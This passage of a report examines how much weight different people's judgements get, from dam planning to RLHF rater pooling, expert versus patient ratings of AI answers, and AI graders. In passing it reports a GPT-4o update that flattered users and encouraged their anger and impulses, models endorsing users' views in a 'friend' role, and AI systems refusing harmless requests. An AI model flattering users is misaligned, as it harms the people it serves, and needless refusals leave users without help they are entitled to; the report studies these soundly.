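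Mistakes about people's aims are also easy to miss. Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn describe a healthy woman who has breast surgery because of an administrative mix-up over her biopsy results. The hospital opens an inquiry. Another woman, who is 78 and has heart failure and breast cancer, has the breast removed on her doctor's advice. She later learns that a friend with breast cancer took hormone therapy instead, and wishes she had done the same. No one investigates her case, because the diagnosis was correct and the operation went well.

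Christiano accepts that making experts faithful to citizens' aims is a large problem. He thinks four things can help:

- Experts may share the aims of the people they work for, as members of the same party or campaign group often do.
- People with overlapping knowledge can pass explanations along a chain, for example from an economist to a policy analyst, then to a journalist and finally to voters.
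- Experts on opposing sides have a reason to expose each other's mistakes.
- Experts who make bad mistakes can lose their reputations, and politicians who rely on them can lose office.

The retired engineer who farms below the dam site would be very useful in such a chain. She can follow most of the hydrologist's model, explain it to her neighbours and warn them if it has a flaw, and she shares their interest in getting it right. Christiano thinks ordinary people can also inform the experts, by suggesting what to study and pointing out facts that the experts' theories can't explain. A farmer who remembers where the water went in the last flood might notice that the model predicts a different path. Christiano would not give that farmer a vote on the model, but he wants researchers to hear from such people.

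Brennan replies that if citizens were good at judging between experts, they wouldn't need to leave the means to experts. That seems too quick, because someone who couldn't design a dam, or choose between two designs, might still notice that an engineer she trusts has raised the alarm. But her protection depends on having such an engineer. Christiano wants every part of society to have associations with their own experts, and admits that his own society is far from achieving this. Poorer groups, who may have the most at stake, are probably also the least able to pay for advice.

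Christiano's proposal is less reassuring when the experts disagree, because it lets politicians act on any theory with substantial support among experts, even if they have no good reason to prefer it to its rivals. If half the valley's hydrologists thought the high dam was safe, a politician who wanted cheap power could choose to believe them. Voters would have set the aims for safety and power, but the politician's own aims would have decided which experts to follow.

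### Giving reasons or giving a veto

One remedy is to require experts to justify their choices to the people affected. *What Deliberative Democracy Means* argues that anyone who imposes a decision on others must publicly give them reasons they can understand. Most farmers can't follow a flood model, so the engineers could not meet this requirement by publishing their equations. But they could state which options they rejected, what each would have cost, and what price they had put on a home. The farmers could then object to the price without disputing the hydrology.

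Even if the engineers must give reasons, they don't have to change anything, so the people affected could also have a veto, as patients do when they refuse an operation. Using a veto is easier than choosing a design, because its holders need only decide whether the proposed dam is worse for them than no dam. A veto would also give the engineers a reason to find out early what the farmers could accept.

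But a patient's refusal mostly affects the patient, whereas the ten households that would lose their homes to the middle dam could stop a project worth £240,000 a year to everyone else. They could refuse generous compensation or hold out for an enormous sum. An unlimited veto would also override the price the valley had voted for, so those ten households would in effect set the aims.

A narrower veto would apply only if the engineers departed from the agreed aims, for instance by flooding an eleventh home or exceeding the agreed risk. The households could count the flooded homes themselves, but they would need a trusted engineer to assess the risk.

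## How weights enter when human judgements train an AI system

Developers of AI chat systems ask people, whose interests may differ, to judge sample answers, and then train the system on those judgements. They therefore have to decide, on purpose or by default, how much each person's judgement counts.

### From comparisons to scores

A language model, the kind of AI system behind most chatbots, first learns to predict the next word in huge quantities of text. This teaches it to reproduce harmful and careless writing along with everything else, so developers train it further on human judgements. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in four steps:

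1. People called raters compare different answers to the same question and say which is better.
2. If several raters judged the same answers, the developer combines their judgements, for example by majority vote.
3. The developer fits a reward model, which can give any answer a score.
4. The developer trains the AI system to produce answers that score highly.

The reward model rests on a formula that links scores to choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a rater prefers A is

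P(A preferred) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

A's score minus the other option's score is the log-odds that a rater prefers A. If the scores are equal, the rater has a 50 per cent chance of choosing A. If A scores one point higher, the chance is 73 per cent, and if it scores two points higher, 88 per cent.

To fit the reward model, as Min, Lee and colleagues explain in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025), the developer gives each comparison a penalty of −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) and looks for the scores that make the total penalty as small as possible. The penalty is 0.13 if the chosen answer scores two points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores two points lower. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the system directly on the chosen and rejected answers, but they also add up a penalty for each comparison.

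Each comparison counts equally in the total, so a rater who supplies 500 has ten times the weight of one who supplies 50, whether or not she judges better or has more at stake. She may only have had more free time.

Unequal workloads don't always matter much. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) calculates a statistic about raters' answers in two ways, weighting every pair of answers equally and weighting every rater equally. The results differ by less than one point in each category of question, but this is one statistic from one set of raters. Workload matters most when the raters who do more of the work want different things from the others.

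### Eighty raters against twenty

In an example made up for this report, 100 raters each compare answers X and Y. X is better by 1 unit for 80 of them, and Y is better by 10 units for the other 20. The units measure each rater's stake, and each rater chooses according to the formula above, with her own benefits in place of the scores.

| | Raters | Chance that each chooses X | Expected choices of X | Total gain from X instead of Y |
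|---|---|---|---|---|
| X is better by 1 | 80 | 73.1% | 58.5 | +80 |
| Y is better by 10 | 20 | 0.005% | 0 | −200 |
| Everyone | 100 | 58.5% | 58.5 | −120 |

The pooled reward model has to match the overall 58.5 per cent preference for X, so it scores X higher than Y by ln(58.5/41.5), or about 0.34. A system that learns to maximise this score will tend to give answer X, even though Y is better for the raters by 1.2 units on average.

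The reward model goes wrong because a rater who strongly prefers Y can do no more than choose it every time. If Y were better for the 20 raters by 1,000 units instead of 10, the model would still score X higher by 0.34. At 10 units, Y is better on average whenever the raters who prefer it make up more than 9 per cent of the total, but the model scores it higher only when they make up more than about 32 per cent.

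Unequal workloads can reverse the result. If each of the 20 supplied three times as many comparisons as each of the others, the model would score Y about 0.33 higher than X. Combining judgements before fitting the model increases X's lead instead. If five raters judge each pair, four from the larger group and one from the smaller, and the developer keeps only the majority's choice, X wins 71 per cent of the time and its lead in the scores grows from 0.34 to 0.88.

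Stake weights would be easy to add to the calculation. If the developer multiplied each comparison's penalty by the rater's stake, the model would score Y higher by about 1.3. Finding out the stakes is harder, because the comparisons barely reveal them. A rater for whom Y is better by 10 units will choose X only about once in 22,000 comparisons, so nobody could distinguish her choices from those of someone with twice as much at stake. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, note that perfectly consistent choices reveal nothing about how much people care.

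*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the pooled reward model as the preferences of a "mythical user" who best explains everyone's choices. It measures the harm with distortion, the same worst-case ratio that Flanigan and colleagues use. If each rater in the example gets nothing from the answer that suits her less, Y provides 2.5 times as much benefit as X. Gölz and colleagues' results imply that when choices are this consistent, no method can guarantee a distortion below about 5 from one comparison per person. The usual methods can do much worse, especially when the developer keeps the trained system close to the original one, as developers normally do.

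They find that a method called Nash learning gives the best possible guarantee. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in a series of pairwise votes. This doesn't help in the example, where Nash learning would also choose X because X wins 58.5 per cent of its comparisons with Y. Like the voting rules that Flanigan and colleagues study, it can limit the loss from not knowing people's stakes but can't recover the stakes.

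With more than two answers, the scores also depend on which answers the raters saw. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) shows that pooling raters' judgements ranks answers by Borda count, the share of its comparisons that an answer wins. An answer can therefore rank higher because the developer compared it with worse alternatives.

### Giving reliable raters more weight

The standard model assumes that all raters share one set of preferences and are equally good at acting on them. Some researchers relax the second assumption by giving each rater *k* a reliability parameter β*ₖ*, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes:

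P(rater *k* prefers A) = σ(β*ₖ*(r(A) − r(B)))

A rater whose β is zero chooses at random, and one with a very high β nearly always chooses the answer with the higher score.

This is the log-odds rule in another form. When A is one point better than B, a rater with a β of 2.2 is right 90 per cent of the time and one with a β of 0.41 is right 60 per cent of the time. The log-odds rule would give the engineer and the farmer these β values as weights if everyone in the valley wanted the same answer about the dam. Fitting the reward model with these parameters gives each rater's choice a weight proportional to her β. The method therefore shares the log-odds rule's main assumption, that there is one right answer for everyone.

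Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, added that people are reliable on some topics and not others. A doctor may be an excellent judge of answers about drug doses but a poor judge of answers about contract law. The developer then has to work out whom to ask about what, without being able to observe anyone's expertise directly.

Daniels-Koch and Freedman tested this on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a moving cart and making a figure walk. Four simulated teachers each specialised in a different part of the task. Choosing a teacher at random for each comparison gave average scores of 396 and 259, while always asking the teacher who knew most about the comparison raised them to 756 and 890. The scores came from only five runs each and varied a lot, but the improvement on the walking task is too large to be chance. But the simulation gave the program each teacher's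 true expertise, which Daniels-Koch and Freedman say wouldn't be possible with real people.

### How newer methods estimate reliability

In 2026, researchers published methods that try to estimate raters' reliability from their comparisons. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each pair of answers has a hidden true preference. Its method estimates those preferences and each rater's reliability together, much as Mulligan's method does with voting records. It drops pairs it estimates to be ties and gives less weight to pairs on which reliable raters disagree.

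The method gives better results on the usual tests. It raised one small language model's success rate against an older OpenAI model on a set of difficult questions from 43.7 to 46.6 per cent. But these tests apply one standard of a good answer to everybody, so they can't measure whether the method serves a minority of raters worse. There is some reason to worry that it does. On one dataset, it treated 29 per cent of pairs as ties, compared with 12 per cent under a simple majority vote. If raters disagreed about those pairs because different answers suited them, the method discarded the comparisons in which weights matter most.

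*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) goes further and lets a rater's weight become negative. Its method learns the reward model and a trust value for each rater together. Raters who usually agree with the model's scores as it learns get positive trust, those who seem to choose at random get almost none, and the method reverses the choices of those who consistently disagree. Reversing choices makes sense for saboteurs, just as negative weights make sense for voters who are usually wrong.

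Like Mulligan's method, this one cannot identify which side is right from agreement alone. Hosseini and colleagues therefore start with equal trust in everyone, so that the majority sets the direction. They tested the method only on simulated raters. It found the right direction in all 200 runs with three reliable raters and one saboteur, and the wrong direction every time with one reliable rater and three saboteurs. They describe the result as "a majority rule rather than a correctness guarantee".

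### When a different interest looks like a mistake

Because both methods infer reliability from agreement, they can mistake unusual interests for poor judgement, as Mulligan's could. Suppose the groups of 80 and 20 raters disagree in the same way on most questions. Hosseini and colleagues' formula fits the choices perfectly if the larger group has a trust value of 0.1, the smaller group has −1, and X scores 10 points higher than Y. Since X gets more votes at the start, the method would probably settle on these values. X would then lead by 10 points, rather than 0.34 under ordinary pooling, because the method treats the smaller group's consistent choice of Y as strong evidence for X.

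Most minorities agree with everyone else about most things, so they would lose less influence. Suppose every rater has a 90 per cent chance of choosing the answer that suits her better. On 70 per cent of questions the same answer suits everyone, and on the other 30 per cent one small group needs the opposite answer from everybody else. A member of that group will choose the answer that suits the majority only 66 per cent of the time (63 percentage points from the shared questions and 3 from mistakes on the others). Her log-odds weight would be 0.66, compared with 2.20 for everyone else. She is as good a judge as they are, but she has less than a third of their weight on every question, including those where her group's interests differ.

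Huang and colleagues' method forces a single correct answer whenever it uses their hidden true preference to decide who is reliable. They say this preference is a statistical device and isn't meant to have that effect.

How much this matters depends on why real raters disagree. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that most disagreements in existing datasets came from things like vague questions and the style of the answers, not random error. They also found that standard reward models favour one answer decisively even when raters are split. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who feels tired, can't concentrate and asks for help. One rater might want the most accurate answer, another the one that sends the user to a doctor, and a third the most reassuring one. None of them has made a mistake, but a choice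 between two answers records only which one each rater picked, not what she thought was at issue.

Some disagreements between raters are mistakes. Min and colleagues look for them by measuring how much each comparison improves or worsens a reward model's performance on a small set of carefully chosen examples. They flagged 100 comparisons this way in a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, and human checkers judged 47 of them mislabelled. This method doesn't need the majority to be right. But whoever chooses the examples decides what counts as a mistake, so a set chosen by domain experts would give weight to comparisons that agree with the experts. If affected users chose the examples instead, the same calculation would show which raters' judgements served those users.

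Another remedy, also suggested for the renters and owners, is to use competence weights within each group and stake weights between groups. The 20 raters would look very reliable when compared with one another. The remedy requires knowing who shares an interest on which question, and the groups must be large enough to give meaningful estimates.

### Choosing whose judgement counts

Developers can also change the weights by choosing the raters, since anyone they turn away has a weight of zero. According to Coyne, the researchers behind InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 system, tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75 per cent of the time, and said openly that they were training the system on their own preferences. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) mentions another project that relied on a "super group" of raters who agreed closely with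 experts.

Coyne argues that screening raters for agreement is reasonable if they stand in for the developer or provide evidence about facts, but not if they represent the public, because removing people who disagree makes the group less representative. He thinks raters who represent the public get their authority from being a random or representative sample. That is closer to one person, one vote than to the proportionality principle, since a representative sample gives no extra weight to the people an answer would affect most.

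Some earlier research on offensive language came closer to weighting by stake. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority Is Wrong*, predicted how individual raters would judge a text and which group the text was about, and used both to estimate how members of that group would judge it. If a post insults disabled people, the estimate follows the views of disabled raters, even if most raters find the post harmless. The group whose views count changes with the text, as weighting by stake requires. But people often also know more about insults aimed at their own group, so someone who cared only about competence might use the same method.

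Gordon and colleagues (2022) made the choice of weights explicit. As Coyne describes it, their "jury learning" models every rater in a dataset and lets the developer decide which people or groups should determine the result, and in what proportion. Suppose a jury of twelve judged X and Y, and the developer averaged the jurors' predicted choices. If the smaller group had two or three seats, matching its share of the raters, X would win. With four seats, Y would win narrowly. Allocating seats in proportion to total stakes would give the group eight or nine. The method requires the developer to choose a jury, which other people can then object to, but it doesn't determine which jury is right.

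Later work mostly protects groups without measuring their stakes. Ramesh and colleagues (2024) give priority during training to the groups whose preferences the system fits worst. This would help the 20 raters, but it would help a group with unusual tastes and very little at stake just as much.

Brodkey and colleagues avoid some of the conflict by giving different users different answers. The developer names the groups in advance, and people can belong to several. The method trains one system for all the groups. It aims to give each group answers that no fixed mixture of answers would beat by much in pairwise votes within that group. In a test using people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. In the example of the 100 raters, a system that could tell the groups apart would give X to the 80 and Y to the 20, for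 an average benefit of 2.8 units, compared with 2 units if everyone got Y.

This solution needs many more raters to cover small groups, because the guarantee depends on how many raters come from each group. For a group that makes up 1 per cent of the population, the developer needs roughly a hundred times as many raters in total as for a guarantee covering only the whole population. The method also considers only the person who gets the answer. When a landlord asks an AI system how to evict someone, the tenant has more at stake than the landlord, but a system that gives landlords the answers they prefer gives the tenant no weight.

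Coyne would collect different kinds of judgement separately. Raters with relevant knowledge could judge whether a medical answer is accurate, a representative sample could judge whether an answer is offensive, and the developer could choose the tone. This is similar to letting the valley's residents set the aims while engineers choose the means, and it would stop a rater's dislike of an answer's tone from counting as evidence about a drug dose. But the developer still has to combine the results, for example as

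total score = *w*₁ × accuracy + *w*₂ × inoffensiveness + *w*₃ × tone

The weights *w* do the same job as the price that the valley puts on a home. Coyne leaves open who should set them.

His survey covers methods that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published, and it describes no deployed system that weights raters by how much the answers affect them. This is only weak evidence that none exists because, as he points out, developers often explain their choices about raters partially or not at all. Outsiders would also find it hard to apply such weights themselves, because a public dataset may not show which raters have the most at stake. One of the two public datasets that Huang and colleagues used doesn't identify its raters, so they treated the first judgement listed for each pair as one person's, the second as another's, and so on.

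## Experts and affected users as judges of AI answers

A developer who wants to weight raters by competence would turn to domain experts, who have recognised training in the subject of an answer. Weighting by stakes would instead favour affected users, meaning anyone whose life the answer bears on, even if someone else typed the question. The choice matters only if the two groups judge the same answers differently, and researchers have checked this in medicine.

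### Patients and doctors on the same answers

In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages* (2025), Bai, Wang and colleagues collected 4,257 text exchanges between cancer patients and 17 Chinese oncologists, and had OpenAI's GPT-4 answer the same questions. Some patients had asked for an explanation of symptoms or test results, and others for help with a treatment decision. Three other oncologists and 20 people in treatment for cancer judged both sets of answers in random order, without the chatbot's usual disclaimers. The table shows the share of answers whose empathy each panel rated "great" or "excellent".

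| | Oncologists' ratings | Patients' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations, written by doctors | 6% | 62% |
| Explanations, written by the chatbot | 76% | 57% |
| Treatment decisions, written by doctors | 30% | 70% |
| Treatment decisions, written by the chatbot | 47% | 17% |

The oncologists thought the chatbot was much kinder than their colleagues. The patients narrowly preferred the doctors' explanations and strongly preferred the doctors' answers about treatment. It is hard to see how the oncologists could be right and the patients wrong about how comforting an answer is, because that depends on how people with cancer take it.

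The oncologists judged 97 per cent of the chatbot's treatment answers fully accurate, against 98 per cent of the doctors', but patients found only 51 per cent of the chatbot's at least moderately trustworthy, against 93 per cent of the doctors'. If the oncologists were right, the patients distrusted many correct answers. But the patients also rated the chatbot's treatment answers as much less complete, so they may have been reacting to correct general advice that didn't fully answer a particular person's question. The patient panel was small and made up of volunteers judging messages that other patients had sent.

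Patients don't always prefer doctors' answers to AI answers. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a review of many comparisons between the two, reports that raters, including patients, clinicians and outsiders, found AI answers more empathetic by about one standard deviation on average.

*Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared answers ChatGPT gave in 2023 to 263 questions about inflammatory bowel disease with answers from a book, mostly written by specialists. Three specialists and three patients rated both sets. Neither group saw a difference in overall quality, and both found ChatGPT's answers more complete. The specialists rated the book's answers higher for accuracy, while the patients rated ChatGPT's higher. The patients also rated the book's answers higher for empathy, but the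 specialists saw no difference.

The three specialists also co-wrote the study, and they may have favoured answers written in their profession's style. With three people on each side, one unusual rater could produce any of these differences. ChatGPT did worse on the 20 questions that doctors and patients had answered together. People who live with a disease may contribute more by helping to write good answers than by grading finished ones.

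*Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2025) found much less disagreement in mental health. The researchers showed pairs of answers to questions from a public forum to 150 American adults, about 70 per cent of whom had been in therapy, and to 23 licensed therapists. In each pair, a therapist had written one answer and an AI system the other, but the researchers didn't mention AI until the rating was over. Both groups rated the AI answers as clearer, more supportive and more respectful, though the evidence from the therapists was weaker because there were so few of them.

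Yet about three-quarters of the users said they would rather get help from a human therapist, and 70 per cent of the therapists said they were extremely unlikely to recommend AI systems for the kind of advice people get in therapy. These views are consistent, since someone can like a reply better and still want a person who will remember her next week and answer for mistakes. A developer who collects only comparisons between answers learns which replies people prefer, but not whether they would rather get help from a person.

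### What users overlook

People without medical training are poor judges of whether a medical answer is true. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) reports that they rated inaccurate AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as doctors' answers, and were willing to act on them.

Other faults are harder to see because the answer contains no false statement. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. The model answered each post three times, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. The researchers looked for what they call endorsement, which means agreeing with the writer's explanation of events or judgement of the other people involved. As a friend, the model endorsed the writer's view more often than it did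 as a therapist, and it offered another perspective less often.

Ninety-four American adults recruited online rated the friend's and the therapist's answers almost equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4. Two clinically trained raters both marked endorsement in 30 places, and a majority of the lay raters spotted it in 18 of them, or 60 per cent. With so few cases, the true share could be from about 42 to 75 per cent.

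The clinically trained raters weren't a very reliable standard either. Their agreement with each other about endorsement was 0.40, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The lay raters' average agreed with the experts' average about as well, but averages are steadier than single ratings, which makes the lay raters' agreement look better by comparison. Endorsement isn't always a fault, because someone whose employer has cheated her may need to hear that she is right to be angry. The study also didn't track whether endorsement left anyone worse off.

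These lay raters were paid to judge replies to strangers and were not affected users themselves. The study therefore shows what people without training miss, but people in distress might miss more or less.

LMArena comes closer to measuring what users want for themselves. On this website, people type their own questions, see answers from two unnamed AI systems and vote for the better one. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) analysed votes on questions without objectively correct answers and found that refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Users often voted for a toxic answer over the refusal. By contrast, among paid raters in a dataset from Anthropic, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 points.

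Some of the LMArena votes were probably fair complaints, since AI systems also refuse harmless requests and the person asking is well placed to say so. But a vote looks the same whether the voter couldn't get help with a crime novel or wanted abuse to send to a neighbour. Movva and colleagues found that relabelling the harmful examples before training improved a model's results on a safety test by 37 per cent, with no loss of general performance. Reversing a vote this way gives the voter negative weight on that question, and the developer decides when to do it.

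OpenAI relied too much on user approval in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulses. That May, OpenAI said the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Before the launch, the small number of users who tried the new version had liked it. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, though the hands-on testing had not explicitly identified flattery. OpenAI followed the users' verdict and later called that the wrong decision.

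This supports using expert raters, but it is weaker evidence against the stakes view than it seems. A click records whether someone liked an answer at that moment, not how the answer affected her life. The people whose anger the system encouraged had the most at stake, and their clicks were a bad measure of their interests. OpenAI could have asked them about the answers a week later, or shown them the answers other people had been getting.

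### When experts disagree with each other

If experts agreed, developers could use their ratings to correct for what users overlook. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested whether three psychiatrists would agree. After 90 minutes of training on the scales, each psychiatrist rated the same 360 answers from four AI models to invented messages about suicide, psychosis, addiction and other problems. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as empathy, correctness and likelihood of harm.

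The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers. The ICC ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight qualities, and researchers usually call anything below 0.40 poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised it only to between 0.22 and 0.56.

The ICC can also be low because the answers are all about equally good, leaving little difference to detect. The ratings deviated by only about half a point on average, so the psychiatrists often gave similar ratings. But they disagreed more about answers on hallucinations and suicide than on attention deficit disorder, and mistakes about suicide can be fatal.

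The widest gap was in scores for boundaries, meaning how clearly an answer acknowledges the limits of an AI system. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers (92.2 per cent) a score of 2. She said in an interview that she gave high marks only to answers that reminded the user they came from an AI and not a professional. Another psychiatrist thought it was enough for an answer to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. She gave a 2 to 96 per cent of the answers he scored 4.

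An average of 3 would describe neither psychiatrist's view. Training on comparisons would lose the strict psychiatrist's view almost completely, because someone who gives nearly every answer the same low mark has no reason to choose one over another. As Movva and colleagues point out, comparisons can reveal a preference for a feature only if some answers have it and others don't. A developer would have to generate answers with the reminder to learn that she wanted one. A method that estimates reliability from agreement might score her as unreliable.

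Her ratings of harm are harder to interpret because the paper says in one place that 5 is the best score on every scale and in another that higher harm scores mean more harm. She gave the highest harm scores of the three, so she judged the answers either more or less harmful than the other two did.

Jafari and colleagues call their study an existence proof, since three psychiatrists trained in the United States can't represent the profession. None of the three rated the same answer twice, so we don't know how consistent each was. But the interviews make it plausible that their disagreement about boundaries was over values. The researchers conclude that averaging experts' ratings is a policy choice, and that relying only on clinicians decides which group gets to define a correct answer. Patients, carers and peer supporters might define it differently. The researchers expect that including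 them would increase the disagreement. That would be a problem for anyone who needs a single score, but it is no reason to leave them out if the disagreement is real.

Experts also find it hard to explain how they judge. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) studied nine specialists in language technology and IT who had scored computer-generated business proposals, a task that involved no affected users. The researchers tried to make a small language model reproduce each expert's scores. Without examples to learn from, it matched the expert's score exactly between 2 and 34 per cent of the time, depending on the expert. In one method, they gave the model a description of each expert's background and then added the expert's own account of how she scored. Adding the account improved the match for only one of the nine experts.

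The experts wrote those accounts after they had finished scoring, so they may have made their reasons seem neater than they were. A larger model might also have made better use of the accounts. Still, the result suggests that a developer can't simply ask experts for their rules and then stop consulting them. Similarly, the testers who thought GPT-4o felt slightly off may have made a useful judgement without being able to state a rule for it.

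### Which questions each group can answer

Some researchers give experts and lay people different questions. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five doctors judged AI answers for accuracy, completeness, urgency and possible harm, while ten lay people judged how trustworthy the answers were and how easy they were to understand and act on. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study in which six clinicians rated quality and empathy and 30 lay people rated their satisfaction. Dividing the questions saves time, but it hides any disagreement between the groups, and the cancer patients' ratings suggest that clinicians are the wrong people to ask about empathy.

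Factual accuracy is close to a common-interest case. Patients, doctors and developers all want the drug dose to be right, so specialists' judgments should get most of the weight, except on facts about the user's own life. A woman who tells an AI system that she can't keep tablets down knows something about how useful its advice is that no pharmacist could.

But people may not know which facts about their own case matter. In *LexPilot* (2026), eight law students and eight students of other subjects read about a real civil case for two minutes and then wrote to a legal assistant as if they were the person suing. The law students included 87 per cent of the key facts and the others 68 per cent. So a lawyer would be better at noticing when the assistant should have asked another question before answering. The experiment probably understates what people know about their own cases, since the students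 were writing from memory about someone else's.

Deciding how much risk is tolerable takes both experts and affected users. Suppose that one in 1,000 people who ask an AI system about a certain kind of headache has a dangerous bleed. The system could tell all of them to go to hospital, or tell them to wait a day unless the pain gets worse. A neurologist can estimate the risk and say what a day's delay would do to the person with the bleed. But she has no special authority on whether avoiding that risk is worth an evening in a waiting room, which is a question for people who get headaches.

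Users' interests can also conflict. Jafari and colleagues point out that an AI system that is quick to end a conversation and refer people elsewhere may harm those who can't afford a professional, while one that is slow to do so may harm people in acute crisis. If 95 users out of 100 find a referral irritating and five need it to stay alive, a majority vote would give the wrong result, as it did when homeowners outvoted renters. Weighting votes by stake would protect the five. But someone in crisis may be unable to judge what she needs, so a developer would do better to ask people who have recovered from one.

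Clarity and warmth are probably the easiest qualities to leave to users to judge, but tone is hard to separate from content. The friend in Chi and colleagues' study was as pleasant as the therapist, and the updated GPT-4o was pleasant too. Users can say whether an answer was kind, but a kind answer that agrees with everything they say may not be in their interest, and trained raters are more likely to notice when it isn't.

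Ratings by experts and affected users leave out effects on people who never use the system, unless a developer asks about them. Suppose a woman tells an AI system that her sister is selfish, and it agrees. The sister may lose a great deal if the two stop speaking, but nobody has asked her what she thinks of the answer. In Chi and colleagues' study, answers in the friend role agreed with the writer's judgement of other people 7 percentage points more often than answers in the therapist role. A good therapist would keep the sister in mind, though the therapist's client is the woman who wrote.

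Votes can work against absent people more directly. In one of the datasets Movva and colleagues analysed, recommending sustainable and eco-friendly options lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 points. The raters may just have disliked unrequested advice. Either way, the people who would breathe cleaner air had no vote, though the proportionality principle would give them one. In the headache example, too, the people most affected by sending everyone to hospital may be the other patients in the queue.

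A developer can't practically find everyone an answer might affect, but it could recruit people from the other side of common disputes. Tenants could rate answers to landlords, and employees could rate answers to managers. These raters would be judging as people with a stake in the answer, so their ratings should count on how it treats them, not on whether it states the law correctly.

### AI models as graders

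Developers can also have AI models grade the answers, which costs much less than paying specialists. The results so far are mixed. In Chi and colleagues' study, two AI graders agreed with the average of the clinically trained raters on endorsement at 0.63 and 0.65, well above the 0.41 for lay raters. The researchers warn that this doesn't mean the graders did better than the experts, because the experts' agreement with each other was measured between single raters, not against an average. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a jury of AI models came within one point of clinicians' scores 79 to 93 per cent of the time, about as close as clinicians came to each other. On safety, the jury was stricter than the clinicians by nearly a full point on average.

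AI graders did badly in other tests. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) tested whether they could tell complete medical answers from incomplete ones. They scored between 0.49 and 0.66 on a measure where 0.5 is chance. To catch 90 per cent of the answers they were looking for, doctors would still have had to read more than 90 per cent of all the answers. In *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models in the Bengali Legal Context* (2025), lawyers saw a clear difference between two models' legal answers, but an AI grader rated them almost the same.

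AI models do well on medical licensing exams, but *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* notes that this doesn't translate directly into answering patients' questions well. This resembles the gap between scoring well on political quizzes and voting well. A high score is evidence of competence, but what matters for a grader is how often it is right about answers like the ones it grades.

Suppose a model were right 95 per cent of the time on this task and specialists 85 per cent. On a common-interest question, the model's log-odds weight would be 2.94 and each specialist's would be 1.73. The model should therefore overrule any one specialist, but two independent specialists who agreed should overrule the model. The competence view gives no extra weight to human beings, so if the gap were wide enough, specialists would have almost no influence on matters of fact.

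Adding more models wouldn't help much if they made the same mistakes. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared experts' and AI models' assessments of research papers on microbes and cancer. The models agreed with individual experts as closely as the experts agreed with each other, but the models' assessments were more alike than the experts' were. Ten models may therefore deserve little more weight than one. Chi and colleagues also warn that AI graders may share blind spots with the models whose answers they grade, and so miss the errors a developer most needs them to find.

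On the stakes view, an AI grader gets no weight of its own, however accurate it is, unless the answers can benefit or harm it. It can still provide facts for affected people to consider, as a hydrologist does when she explains her flood model to the residents of a valley.

A model might also predict what affected people would say. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) asked AI models legal questions that earlier researchers had asked lay people and legal professionals from elite law schools, and most of the models' answers were closer to the lay people's. But matching lay people in general does not show that models can predict what tenants facing eviction would want, and simulated survey respondents have tended to be least accurate about small groups. Predicting people's judgements also gives them no way to object when the prediction is wrong.

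AI graders also need instructions. Those in Chi and colleagues' study followed a scoring guide the researchers had developed with a clinical psychologist, so the psychologist's idea of good support influenced thousands of scores. A grader following the strict psychiatrist's standard for boundaries would mark down nearly every answer for not saying that it came from an AI, while one following her colleague's standard would pass most of the same answers. Making the grader more accurate wouldn't settle which standard to use, and people who turn to these systems in a crisis have at least as much at stake in that choice as the psychiatrists do.
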